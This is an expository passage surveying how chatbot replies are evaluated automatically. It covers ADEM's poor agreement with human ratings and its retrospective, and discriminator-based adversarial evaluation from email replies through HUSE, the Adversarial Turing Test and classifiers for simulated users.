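The average human rating of 1.9 for high-scoring replies is a similar warning. Selecting replies for a high score also selects for the metric's mistakes, so any imperfect metric will look worse on them than on typical replies. The result is therefore weak evidence about ADEM's accuracy on ordinary replies. But a developer who uses a metric to pick the best of many candidates is selecting in the same way, and ADEM is unsuitable for that.

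### Tests on other people's ratings

Stress tests use unusual replies, so they don't show how well ADEM agrees with people about ordinary ones. Before the ADEM paper came out, the team had tried the metric on the Twitter and Ubuntu responses from the 2016 study that compared nine metrics, and its scores didn't correlate with the human ratings at all. Lowe disclosed this in a 2019 essay on ML Retrospectives, a site where researchers reassess their own papers.

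The team had expected this for Ubuntu's technical chat but not for Twitter. They put it down to differences in how they had collected the data and to the raters, who were computer science students in 2016 and crowdworkers for ADEM. Lowe now thinks the team should have treated the result as a warning and mentioned it in the paper.

The 2016 Twitter data had only 100 responses. If the correlation was zero, its 95% interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.20, which allows a weak correlation but excludes one like the published 0.43. The new data came from the same website as ADEM's training data, and four of the five sources of responses were of the same types. ADEM therefore had trouble with an easier test than scoring a new chatbot.

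*GRADE* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2020) also found that ADEM agreed poorly with human ratings. It tested ADEM on three collections of everyday conversation, using responses from one model that retrieved them and one that generated them. Eight to ten crowdworkers rated how coherent each response was with its context. Only one of ADEM's six Spearman correlations with these ratings was statistically significant, at 0.18, and the others ranged from −0.04 to 0.09. Each correlation is imprecise because it comes from about 150 responses, but the average of the six is only 0.06. The ratings were not simply unpredictable, since BERTScore's correlations in one collection were 0.34 and 0.24, compared with −0.04 and 0.06 for ADEM.

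A student ran a smaller check and emailed Lowe the results. The student had ADEM score 84 handmade responses in seven groups. The true replies averaged 3.1, while general replies and ones that the student labelled "trash" both averaged 2.9. The other four groups had these averages:

| | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the context | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Irrelevant to the context | 3.5 | 2.7 |

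ADEM scored short irrelevant replies higher than the true replies and the same as short relevant ones. Long irrelevant replies scored 0.4 points below long relevant ones and 0.8 points below short irrelevant ones. Lowe suspects that the "trash" replies did reasonably well because ADEM replaces words outside its vocabulary with a placeholder. He notes that the sample is small and not typical of Twitter, and with about a dozen replies per group, the averages are imprecise. He still found ADEM's failure disconcerting.

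### Lowe's diagnosis

Lowe attributes ADEM's poor performance on new data to the small size of the dataset and to its human-written replies being too short. The team had paid the crowdworkers poorly and offered no bonus for longer replies. He believes a small group of workers wrote most of the replies, as fast as they could. He doubts that sampling long replies more often during training fully removed ADEM's preference for short ones.

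The bias towards short replies fits the student's results and the success of "fantastic! how are you?", but it can't be the whole explanation. If ADEM only rewarded short replies, cutting each of the Microsoft replies down to its nouns should have raised their average score, but it fell slightly, from 2.75 to 2.73.

The size of the dataset is also only part of the problem, since doubling the number of ratings had hardly improved ADEM's correlation. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* describes a test that continued ADEM's training on far more data, about 15,000 everyday contexts, each with five suitable replies and five random ones. ADEM then told suitable replies from random ones with 64.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This was the lowest accuracy of the six trained metrics tested, and below the 69% that BLEU-2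 reached with four references. ADEM's scores still clustered around the middle of the scale. The labels only marked replies as suitable or unsuitable, so the test doesn't show what more human ratings would have done, but it suggests that ADEM's design was a problem as well as its data.

Lowe also admits to faults in how the team presented the work. They didn't tell readers that they had hand-picked the paper's main examples, two where ADEM's scores made sense and one where they didn't. They also couldn't release the ratings because they had forgotten to tell the crowdworkers that the data would be public, which McGill University's ethics board required. This made it harder for others to discover the bias towards short replies.

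The paper won an award and many researchers cited it, but Lowe knew of nobody who had used ADEM to evaluate a dialogue system. In The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*, he recalls several conversations with researchers who had tried ADEM and found that it didn't work very well on their datasets. He hesitated to update the paper because he didn't want to spend time on rigorous new tests, and informal results seemed out of place in it.

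### What might still work

On his web page, Lowe doesn't recommend ADEM but suspects that better and larger versions of its methods could work. In his essay, he writes that they would need plenty of responses from many different dialogue models, and a range of human-scored references for comparison instead of a single one. He thinks scoring a new response would then be quite feasible, but several references for the same context are hard to get. He considers a better dataset the top priority. He also asks whether a scale from 1 to 5 is suitable when people use it so differently, and whether neural evaluators favour neural chatbots.

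Sai and colleagues recommend a non-linear formula instead. This would remove the restriction on responses that lie between two others and allow the score to peak at a good reply. But it wouldn't correct a bias in the ratings, and a more flexible model might learn that bias more thoroughly.

Lowe's next metric, developed with Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, was trained without human ratings. In *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (2020), they object that a model like ADEM needs a large new set of human ratings for every dataset. They instead trained their evaluator to tell real replies from false ones, which a program can produce in any quantity.

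## The proposal to score a system by whether a classifier can detect it

In 2016, before Lowe's later metric, two Google researchers proposed a way to score chatbots without human ratings. They suggested training a classifier, the discriminator, to tell a chatbot's replies from human ones, and scoring the chatbot by how often the discriminator is wrong. Nobody has to label the training replies by hand, because the researchers already know where each one came from. In an experiment with email replies, this adversarial evaluation detected two known weaknesses of the system. But a discriminator's accuracy measures how much machine replies differ from human ones, including in ways that don't make them worse.

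### From the Turing test to a trained classifier

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) compares adversarial evaluation to this test, except that a trained classifier replaces the human judge to save time and money.

A more direct source is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained together, often on images. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. Adversarial evaluation also uses a discriminator, but only to score a finished system.

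Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, had already scored text this way. They compared two language models that filled in the last fifth of sentences from e-books, mostly fiction. One was a standard recurrent network, and the other also used a vector representing the whole sentence. Comparing the probabilities the models gave to the true endings would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained classifiers on 320,000 sentences, half with true endings and half with generated ones. They defined the adversarial error as the classifier's accuracy minus 50%, so a perfect imitation would score 0.

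The better classifier was 88.9% accurate on the standard model's endings and 85.6% accurate on the other model's. The standard model was easier to detect because its endings were less varied and often generic, such as "he said". Yet a separate language model rated the standard model's sentences as slightly more probable, since stock phrases raise a probability score.

### The email-reply experiment

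Vinyals, one of Bowman's co-authors, then tried the method on dialogue. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, a short research note first presented at a 2016 workshop, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) tested a model that generates email replies. They had trained it in the same way and on the same data as the model behind Smart Reply, a Gmail feature that suggests short answers.

Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, describe how that model works. A recurrent network reads the incoming message and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming first in the reply. It then does the same for the second word, given the first, and so on. The probability of a whole reply is the product:

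P(reply | message) = P(word 1 | message) × P(word 2 | message, word 1) × …

Training raises the probability of the replies that people actually sent. Privacy rules prevented the engineers from reading individual emails, so an evaluation without human raters was especially attractive.

The discriminator was a separate recurrent network that read a message and a reply and estimated the probability that a person had written the reply. It is an unreferenced metric, because it scores a reply without comparing it to a reference reply. Kannan and Vinyals trained it on emails held back from the generator's training, keeping the real reply for half of them and substituting one from the generator for the other half. The generator didn't change during this training, unlike in a GAN, where the generator is trained too.

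The discriminator identified the source of a reply correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kannan and Vinyals note that even this accuracy might be unexpected, because the discriminator was no more powerful than the generator. But its task is arguably easier, because it needs to find only one difference from human replies, while the generator must match them in every respect to escape detection.

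### Long replies and stock phrases

The researchers tested what the discriminator had learned by having the generator write 100 replies to each of 100 donated emails. They ranked the replies by discriminator score and by the probability the generator gave them.

The discriminator's scores rose strongly with length, and long replies scored well even when they were incoherent. Models of this type were known to write replies that are too short, so length helps distinguish their replies from human ones. Suppose that 30% of human replies and 10% of generated ones have more than ten words. A long reply is then three times as likely to be human as generated, and a discriminator that used only length would give any long reply a 75% chance of being human. ADEM had the opposite bias and gave short replies high scores.

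Among replies of equal length, the two rankings had an average Spearman correlation of −0.02, so they were essentially unrelated. These are the top three replies for two of the emails:

| Email | Top by discriminator score | Top by generator probability |
|---|---|---|
| Are you going to Matt's party on Sunday? | Ya / Maybe / Yeah | Yes / No / yes |
| Actually, yes, let's move it to Monday. | Oh alright. / That's fine / Good | Ok thank you / That's fine / thank you! |

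"Thank you" was consistently missing from the discriminator's top replies. Smart Reply's developers already knew their model overused common phrases, and had added a penalty for replies that suit many different messages. The discriminator therefore detected two real weaknesses, length and lack of variety, that no one had specified in advance.

This doesn't mean that the classifier recognised good replies. "Ya" is no better an answer than "Yes", and Kannan and Vinyals warn that rarer wording is not necessarily better. The correlation of −0.02 isn't evidence that the classifier can tell good replies from bad, since random scores would also give a value near zero.

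The researchers collected no human ratings of quality. They write that they lack evidence that a system with lower discriminator accuracy would do better in human evaluation. They also tested only one generator, so the experiment can't show whether discriminator accuracy would rank several systems as people do.

### What the accuracy measures

For a given message, let h(y) be the probability that a person sends reply y, and m(y) the probability that the machine does. A discriminator labels some set S of replies as human and all others as machine. Write h(S) and m(S) for the shares of human and machine replies that fall in S. If half the test replies are human,

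accuracy = ½ h(S) + ½ [1 − m(S)] = ½ + ½ [h(S) − m(S)]

The best choice of S contains every reply that people give more often than the machine does. Each of these adds to h(S) − m(S), and any other reply would reduce it or leave it unchanged. The largest possible value of h(S) − m(S) is the total variation distance, TV, which is also half the sum of all the differences:

TV = ½ Σ |h(y) − m(y)|

best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

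The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when people give each reply as often as the machine does, and 1 when they have no replies in common. With many messages, one uses the average TV across them. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) includes a proof of this standard result.

Suppose these are the possible answers to a party invitation:

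| Reply | People | Machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 40% | 60% | −20 |
| yeah | 30% | 10% | +20 |
| no | 20% | 25% | −5 |
| maybe | 10% | 5% | +5 |

The absolute differences add up to 50 percentage points, and TV is half of that, 0.25. The best discriminator labels "yeah" and "maybe" as human. It correctly classifies 40% of the human replies and 85% of the machine replies, for an average accuracy of 62.5%, the same as in the email experiment.

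The discriminator in that experiment may not have been the best possible, so its accuracy gives only a lower limit on the distance. TV is at least 2 × 0.625 − 1, or 0.25, so at least a quarter of the generator's replies would have to change for their frequencies to match the human ones. In the party example, 20 of every 100 machine replies would have to change from "yes" to "yeah", and 5 from "no" to "maybe".

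High accuracy on new examples therefore shows that two sources differ, but a weak discriminator can have low accuracy even when they do. Bowman and colleagues also tried a simple classifier that used only word counts. On the same endings from the standard model, its accuracy of 78.3% implies a distance of at least 0.57, while the better classifier's 88.9% implies at least 0.78.

### Human-likeness and quality

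A discriminator's accuracy measures how well it can tell a system's replies from human ones, not how good the replies are. If a chatbot's replies were always excellent but always began with "Good question!", a discriminator would detect it almost every time, because people rarely write like this. No discriminator could do better than 50% against a chatbot that reproduced human replies at their natural frequencies, including the insults, misspellings and lazy answers. Most users would still prefer the first chatbot.

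Kannan and colleagues, who developed Smart Reply, limited its suggestions to an approved set to exclude replies that can be common in real email but that they would not want to suggest, such as "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". This makes the suggestions better but also easier to detect. Suppose that 40% of human replies fall outside the set. A discriminator that labels replies outside the set as human and those inside as machine would be right about 40% of the human replies and all of the machine's, an accuracy of 70%. The 40% figure is plausible because more than 40% of the replies in a sample of 10 million short replies occurred only once.

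A recent test of simulated customers found a similar conflict. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, had seven language models play customers in technical-support chats, and trained a separate classifier to detect each one. They also asked volunteers to compare whole conversations from four of the models and from real customers. Three of the models came out as follows, with the volunteers' votes converted to Elo ratings, as in chess:

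| Model | Classifier accuracy, single messages | Classifier accuracy, whole conversations | Realism (Elo) | Coherence (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 63.6% | 98.6% | 947 | 897 |
| Llama | 80.0% | 99.8% | 992 | 944 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.9% | 100% | 845 | 1036 |

GPT-4o-mini was the easiest to detect, and people also rated it the least realistic. But among the first three models, they rated its customers the most coherent and those of Gemma, the hardest of the three to detect, the least coherent. A model can be both realistic and coherent, though. The fourth model, a version of Qwen, was the hardest to detect in whole conversations (97.7%), and people rated its customers about as realistic and coherent as real ones.

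In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025), nine language models imitated social media users, each writing 20 candidate replies to a post. The researchers picked the candidate most likely to pass as human and, separately, the one closest in meaning to the user's real reply. The two picks matched only 5% to 10% of the time, where chance would give 5%. A good reply may differ from the one the user wrote, so this doesn't measure quality directly, but it suggests that a human-sounding style has little to do with content. Toxicity was among the most useful clues for telling people from machines on all three platforms tested. If people wrote more rudely than the models, a model could become harder to detect by being rude.

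People don't necessarily want human-like replies. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that users preferred language model responses with a less human-like tone, although the difference was only about 4% in one dataset. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) also found that people don't always prefer human-written texts to machine-written ones.

Discriminator accuracy is much more relevant when imitation is the goal. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) built simulated users to test a mental-health chatbot before release. Overly cooperative simulated users would hide the chatbot's failures, so it is useful for them to reproduce human faults. The researchers repeatedly trained the simulator to evade a discriminator, then compared how often 14 versions of the chatbot failed with simulated and with real users. The correlation between the two failure rates rose from 0.53 before this training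 to 0.82 after two rounds. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 14 versions, but they suggest that the less detectable simulator was also more useful.

### Sampled replies and best-scoring replies

How a system chooses its words also affects how easy it is to detect. It can sample, drawing each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Or it can look for the most probable reply, usually with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial replies at each step and extends them.

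Kannan and Vinyals trained their discriminator on sampled replies, but chatbots typically use the most probable reply or something close to it. They note that sampled replies are harder for a discriminator to detect, but that people usually prefer replies produced with some search for a probable one. Developers who used discriminator accuracy to choose between sampling and search could therefore pick the method that people like less.

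The party example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model has learned the human probabilities perfectly. If it samples its replies from them, no discriminator can exceed 50% accuracy. If it always gives the most probable reply, its reply is always "yes". A discriminator that labels every "yes" as machine is right about all the machine's replies and the 60% of human replies that are something else, for an accuracy of 80%. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, and "yes" is a good answer.

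Hashimoto and colleagues measured a similar effect on replies to Reddit comments. They lowered the model's temperature, a setting that makes probable words even more likely to be chosen, from 1.0 to 0.7. Crowdworkers rated how typical each reply was, and the researchers trained one classifier on these ratings alone and another on the ratings plus the model's own probability for the reply:

| Information used by the classifier | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 | Accuracy at temperature 0.7 |
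|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 72% | 54% |
| Human ratings and model probability | 72% | 75.5% |

At the lower temperature, the ratings alone hardly separated the model's replies from human ones, but the other classifier still detected them easily. That classifier's accuracy rose slightly, which could be due to chance because each test used only 200 replies.

Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the difference to a loss of variety, which ordinary human ratings miss. A rater who sees one good reply at a time can't tell that the system gives the same reply to everyone. A discriminator can learn to detect this repetition from thousands of examples. Kannan and Vinyals suggest improving this detection by showing the discriminator several replies together.

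### Discriminators or critics trained on ratings

Kannan and Vinyals consider three ways to evaluate chatbots. Ideally, people would rate every published system consistently, but this would be slow and prohibitively expensive. Researchers could instead collect a large set of ratings once and train a critic to score all later systems, the approach behind ADEM. Kannan and Vinyals expected such a critic to do badly on systems unlike those in its training data, and thought researchers would end up exploiting its weaknesses.

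They therefore explored discriminators, which need only real conversations and a system's replies to the same messages. Each research group could share a discriminator trained on its own system, and everyone could test new systems against the whole collection.

ADEM's later failures support their warning about critics, but a shared discriminator has much the same problem. One trained on the email generator learns that machine replies are short and full of thanks, so it could give high scores to a new system that rambles. In *On the Use of Linguistic Features*, Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2021) likewise warn that adversarial evaluation, although it needs no ratings, may overfit in the same ways as critics trained on them.

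Training a new discriminator for each system, as Veyret and colleagues did, avoids this problem but makes comparisons less certain. Each discriminator's accuracy is only a lower limit on how far the system's replies are from human ones. If one system's discriminator reaches 70% and another's reaches 65%, the second system may be more human-like, or its discriminator may have missed some flaws. Using the same network design and amount of training data for both makes the comparison fairer, but one system's flaws may still be harder for that design to learn.

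## Tests of whether adversarial evaluation can be trusted

A discriminator may have low accuracy because the chatbot writes like a person or because the discriminator is poor. In 2017, two groups of researchers tried to distinguish these explanations, one by testing discriminators on cases with known answers and the other by having people do the discriminator's task. The discriminators did only moderately well, and a chatbot that drew its words at random scored far better than more sensible ones. Later work made discriminators harder to fool, but there is still little evidence that their scores agree with human ratings of quality.

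### Four checks with known answers

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, score a chatbot by its adversarial success:

adversarial success = 1 − discriminator accuracy

A chatbot that the discriminator always detects scores 0, and one whose replies are indistinguishable from human ones scores 0.5. But every chatbot also scores 0.5 if the discriminator guesses at random or gives every reply the same label. Li and colleagues therefore ran four checks in which they knew what a perfect discriminator would do:

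| Examples labelled "human" | Examples labelled "machine" | Correct adversarial success |
|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues | 0.5 |
| Machine dialogues | Machine dialogues | 0.5 |
| Human dialogues | Random utterances | 0 |
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues with the reply replaced by the utterance that came after it | 0 |

The evaluator reliability error is the average distance between a discriminator's results and the correct values. For example, results of 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 give an error of (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4)/4, or 0.15.

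The researchers tried four discriminators. The simplest used only word counts and had an error of 0.232. A neural network that joined the vectors of the separate utterances had an error of 0.209, and a hierarchical network, which reads words and then utterances as ADEM's encoder does, had one of 0.193. The best discriminator, with an error of 0.152, combined word counts, the hierarchical network's vectors, and the probabilities of the reply given the message and of the message given the reply.

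These errors are larger than they look, because tossing a coin gives an error of only 0.25. A coin has no error on the two checks that compare like with like, and an error of 0.5 on the other two. Any discriminator should do about as well as a coin on the like-with-like checks, since they contain nothing to learn, so nearly all of its error must come from the other two. Its average accuracy on those two is therefore roughly 1 − 2 × error, which is 54% for word counts, 61% for the hierarchical network and 70% for the best discriminator. Li and colleagues used the hierarchical network for the rest of their tests because it is a single model trained end to end.

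### Random sampling beats every other system

Li and colleagues then scored seven ways of producing replies, using networks trained on film subtitles. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word. The two mutual-information methods try to avoid replies that would suit any message. The two adversarially trained systems learned by receiving a discriminator's probability that their reply was human as a reward. (REGS rewards each word separately, while REINFORCE gives one reward for the whole reply.)

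| System | Adversarial success | Machine-versus-random accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.037 | 0.942 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.049 | 0.945 |
| Mutual information, reranking a list of replies | 0.073 | 0.953 |
| Mutual information, penalising common replies | 0.090 | 0.880 |
| Adversarial training, REINFORCE | 0.080 | 0.945 |
| Adversarial training, REGS | 0.098 | 0.952 |
| Random sampling | 0.372 | 0.679 |

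Random sampling came far closer to the ideal of 0.5 than any other system, so a developer who relied on adversarial success would have chosen it. Yet Li and colleagues describe its replies as sometimes incoherent, irrelevant or even ungrammatical. It answered "what are you going to do?" with "get him outta here first!", and another reply mostly repeated the word "objects".

The discriminator's weakness on the earlier checks probably explains the result. A classifier that is poor at judging whether a reply fits its context has to rely on surface features, such as stock phrases. Greedy decoding and beam search produce these phrases constantly, while sampling produces a mix of words closer to human writing.

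To catch such cases, the researchers also measured machine-versus-random accuracy, which is how accurately a classifier can tell a chatbot's replies from human replies drawn at random from other conversations. They count high values as good, because a chatbot whose replies resemble random ones is probably ignoring the context. Sampling had the lowest value, 0.679.

This measure also has a serious flaw. A chatbot that always said "I don't know" would score close to 1, because its replies would be very easy to tell from random human ones. A chatbot that reproduced human replies perfectly would score much lower. Its score would equal the discriminator's accuracy at telling real human replies from random ones, which was one of the original checks. The hierarchical network averaged about 61% on that check and the one with the following utterance, so even if it only guessed on the latter, its accuracy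 on random replies was at most about 73%. A perfect imitator would therefore score no more than about 0.73, well below greedy decoding's 0.945 and not far from sampling's 0.679. Neither number clearly distinguishes the sampled replies from good imitation, so one has to read them to see that they are bad.

### One comparison with human judges

Li and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare an adversarially trained system with a mutual-information system on 200 items, with three judges for each. For single replies, the adversarially trained system won 62% of the comparisons and lost 18%, with 20% ties. For simulated three-turn conversations, it won 72% and lost 10%.

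This is good evidence that adversarial training improved the chatbot, but weak evidence for adversarial success as a metric. The same kind of system ranked higher on both the metric and the judges' ratings, but when only two systems are compared, a worthless metric would match the judges' order half the time, and there is no correlation to calculate. The metric also did little to indicate how strongly people would prefer one system, since the best adversarially trained system led the mutual-information systems by at most 0.025. The judges didn't rate random sampling, which would have been the most useful comparison because the metric and human judgment seem most likely to conflict there.

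Adversarial success may also favour adversarially trained systems. Li and colleagues expected these systems to do well because their training objective resembles the metric. The training and evaluation discriminators were separate models, but two similar networks can easily miss the same flaws.

### How well people do on the same task

Bruni and Fernández (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, gave people the same task as the discriminator: deciding whether the last utterance in a passage was the real continuation or a random one. They trained the discriminator, a recurrent network, on about 3.3 million short passages from telephone calls, movie scripts and subtitles. In half the examples, a random utterance had replaced the last one. They then showed 137 crowdworkers 900 new passages, 300 from each source, and collected three judgments per passage.

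In a second test, the fake replies came from a simple neural chatbot trained on subtitles. The discriminator had never seen generated replies in training. These are the accuracies in both tests, where guessing would give 50%:

| Source | People, real vs random | Discriminator, real vs random | People, real vs generated | Discriminator, real vs generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 67.0% | 58.3% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
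| Movie scripts | 67.7% | 67.7% | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| Subtitles | 64.0% | 73.7% | 51.1% | 70.0% |

People recognised random replies only about two thirds of the time, and agreement between them was low, at about 0.30 on a kappa-like scale. They saw only one or two utterances of context, which many random replies could plausibly follow.

This suggests that Li and colleagues set an impossible standard when they required 100% accuracy on random replies. If people were right 66% of the time on both of the harder checks, their evaluator reliability error would be about 0.17, between the errors of the hierarchical network and the best discriminator. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different data, but it suggests that the discriminators did poorly partly because the task is hard.

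The discriminator seems to have relied on how similar the last utterance was to its context. Bruni and Fernández compared its internal vectors for the two and found that they were closer in passages it labelled real than in passages it labelled fake. A response can stay on topic and still be bad, so similarity is a limited guide to quality.

The test with generated replies is small. For each source, it used 30 real and 30 generated replies, so the discriminator's accuracy p comes from n = 60 decisions. An approximate 95% interval is

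p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Source | Correct decisions | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 34 of 60 | 56.7% | 44% to 69% |
| Movie scripts | 38 of 60 | 63.3% | 51% to 76% |
| Subtitles | 42 of 60 | 70.0% | 58% to 82% |
| All three | 114 of 180 | 63.3% | 56% to 70% |

The discriminator may have done no better than chance on telephone calls, and its result on movie scripts is borderline. Taken together, the results show that it beat chance, but not that it did better on subtitles than on telephone calls. Bruni and Fernández attribute this apparent difference to the larger amount of training data from subtitles.

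People couldn't tell generated replies from real ones, labelling 72% of the real replies and 73% of the generated ones as real. Bruni and Fernández conclude that the discriminator may detect patterns that people don't notice, but they leave open whether such patterns help in building chatbots that talk to people.

The researchers had left out repeated replies and any with a placeholder for an unknown word, because these would have made the task trivial. This removed some of the simple chatbot's most obvious faults, including the repetition that a discriminator is supposed to catch. The short contexts also made bad replies harder to recognise. The result therefore doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as a person.

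Models can still easily reach the 50% limit when people choose between single replies. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, two annotators compared a real reply with one from a small language model and chose the more natural and appropriate one. They preferred the model's reply 36.5% of the time before it was trained on everyday conversations and 49.75% of the time after the most successful training. This kind of comparison could hardly show any further improvement in the model.

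### HUSE: adding human ratings and model probabilities

Hashimoto and colleagues argue that neither people nor neural networks make good discriminators. People don't notice a lack of variety, and networks have to learn from whole texts, which the researchers think may be no easier than generating good text. Their alternative, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), reduces each reply to two numbers.

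In principle, the best discriminator needs only the probability h(y) that a person gives a reply y and the probability m(y) that the machine does. It labels the reply as human when h(y) is greater than m(y).

The value of m(y) comes from the chatbot. Nobody knows h(y), so HUSE replaces it with the average of 20 crowdworkers' ratings of how typical the reply is. On Reddit sentences, these averages correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of how often each sentence occurred. A classifier then labels each reply as human or machine-written, based on the 16 replies closest to it in m(y) and average rating. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it runs from 0 for a system that is always detectable to 1 for one that is indistinguishable from people.

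Running the same classifier on the human ratings alone gives HUSE-Q, a measure of quality. The difference between the two gives a measure of diversity:

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

Converted to these scales, the discriminator accuracies for replies to Reddit comments at temperatures of 1.0 (plain random sampling) and 0.7 become:

| | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| HUSE-Q (quality) | 0.56 | 0.92 |
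| HUSE-D (diversity) | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| HUSE | 0.56 | 0.49 |

This separates the quality of replies from their variety, which adversarial success combines. HUSE-Q shows that random sampling produces many replies that people find odd, and HUSE-D shows that lowering the temperature reduces variety. The combined score is still slightly better for random sampling, and Hashimoto and colleagues put HUSE for beam search at about 0 because its replies vary so little. HUSE-Q is therefore more useful than the combined score to a developer who cares mainly about good replies.

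Even HUSE-Q measures how typical a reply is, so an unusually good reply could lower the score. Like any discriminator's accuracy, HUSE can show that a system differs from people but can't prove that there is no difference.

The main drawback of HUSE is the number of human ratings it needs. Rating 200 replies 20 times each takes 4,000 ratings per system, although Hashimoto and colleagues found that 10 raters per reply were enough for systems that are easy to detect. HUSE therefore lacks the main advantage of an automatic metric. It also needs the system's own probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for a commercial chatbot.

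### The Adversarial Turing Test

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, kept the discriminator fully automatic and tried to make it harder to fool. They began with a classifier trained to tell human Reddit replies from those of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Training then alternated between two phases:

1. In the attack phase, a generator learns to write replies that the discriminator scores as human, until the discriminator's accuracy drops below a set level.
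2. In the defence phase, the discriminator trains on these replies and on those from all earlier attacks, until its accuracy has recovered on every set.

A GAN works similarly, but its discriminator trains only against the latest generator and can lose its ability to detect earlier ones. Gao and colleagues also restart the generator from its original state before each attack. Otherwise the generator tends to get stuck producing ungrammatical replies that the discriminator misclassifies only because they are unfamiliar.

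The final score also accounts for relevance by taking the geometric mean of two classifiers' outputs, one trained to tell human replies from machine ones and the other to tell real replies from random ones. If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is √0.09, or 0.3, so a human-sounding reply that is irrelevant to the context scores low. This is a better use of random replies than Li and colleagues' separate check, because the relevance classifier is trained on human replies and doesn't give a chatbot a higher score for having a recognisable style.

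After about 30 rounds, the discriminator's accuracy stayed above 75%. The researchers then compared it with three alternatives: a classifier with ordinary training, a GAN's discriminator, and a version of their own method that doesn't encourage varied attacks. These are the accuracies on several kinds of machine reply:

| Source of machine replies | Ordinary training | GAN | Without varied attacks | Adversarial Turing Test |
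|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a line from the context | 97.7% | 81.6% | 55.0% | 96.7% |
| DialoGPT, greedy | 80.7% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 87.7% |
| DialoGPT, sampling | 45.8% | 48.2% | 59.7% | 69.5% |
| The most successful trained attacker | 51.8% | 41.0% | 35.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-3, greedy | 69.9% | 78.0% | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-3, sampling | 46.0% | 58.9% | 54.6% | 62.6% |

The ordinary classifier did slightly worse than chance on sampled replies, even those from DialoGPT, the system it was trained on. The Adversarial Turing Test did considerably better, and it transferred to GPT-3, which was not in any discriminator's training data. This partly addresses the concern that a discriminator learns only the patterns of one system.

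Sampled replies are still much harder to detect than greedy ones, by 23 percentage points for GPT-3, so ranking by this accuracy would still favour sampling whether or not its replies were better. Gao and colleagues show that the discriminator is more robust, which matters if developers train chatbots against it. But they report no human ratings of the replies, so their results don't show that its scores follow quality.

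The attacker's replies reportedly became more human-like during training, but the example from round 40 is a poor reply. Asked "Why does anything exist?", the attacker began, "Man, as an Buddhist, that answer is, in fact, no."

### Recent classifiers for simulated users

Much recent work uses human-or-machine classifiers to score simulated users, which are meant to imitate people. These classifiers are now far more accurate than those of 2017, which creates a new problem. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini to tell real shoppers' conversations with a chatbot from simulated ones. It reached 99% accuracy, and even a classifier based on single words and word pairs reached 92%.

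The human-likeness score is the classifier's probability that a conversation is human. It averaged 0.004 across three very different simulators, so it was useless for ranking them. Other measures did show differences. For example, simulators that learned from real conversations matched people's behaviour more closely than one that relied on a written prompt.

Meshi and colleagues then trained discriminators on one simulator each. The one trained on the prompted simulator detected that simulator's conversations perfectly, but recognised only 4% of conversations from a fine-tuned simulator as synthetic. It gave the fine-tuned simulator's conversations an average human-likeness score of 0.96. The discriminator trained on the fine-tuned simulator was 97.8% accurate on the prompted one. A discriminator can therefore miss nearly all the conversations from a simulator it wasn't trained on, which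 is a serious problem for sharing discriminators between research groups. The researchers collected no human ratings of realism, so it is unknown how well the score agrees with human judgement.

Three other groups did compare a classifier with people. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly trained a simulated user to evade a discriminator, and had members of their team pick the real session from 100 pairs for each version. As training went on, both the discriminator and the team found the simulator harder to detect:

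| Version | Discriminator's correlation with the true labels, turn 10 | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 0.80 | 67% |
| After round 1 | 0.58 | 64% |
| After round 2 | 0.51 | 56% |
| After round 3 | 0.34 | 55% |

The order is the same in both columns, which is encouraging. But the four systems are versions of one simulator, and each human figure is based on 100 pairs, so its margin of error is almost 10 points either way.

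*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49, at the level of individual conversations, between a classifier's scores and annotators' judgments of whether the customer was human. Sixteen annotators judged 87 conversations. The classifier uses 19 features of the customer's messages, such as their length and how often the customer pushes back. The 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.31 to 0.64 if each conversation counts as one observation.

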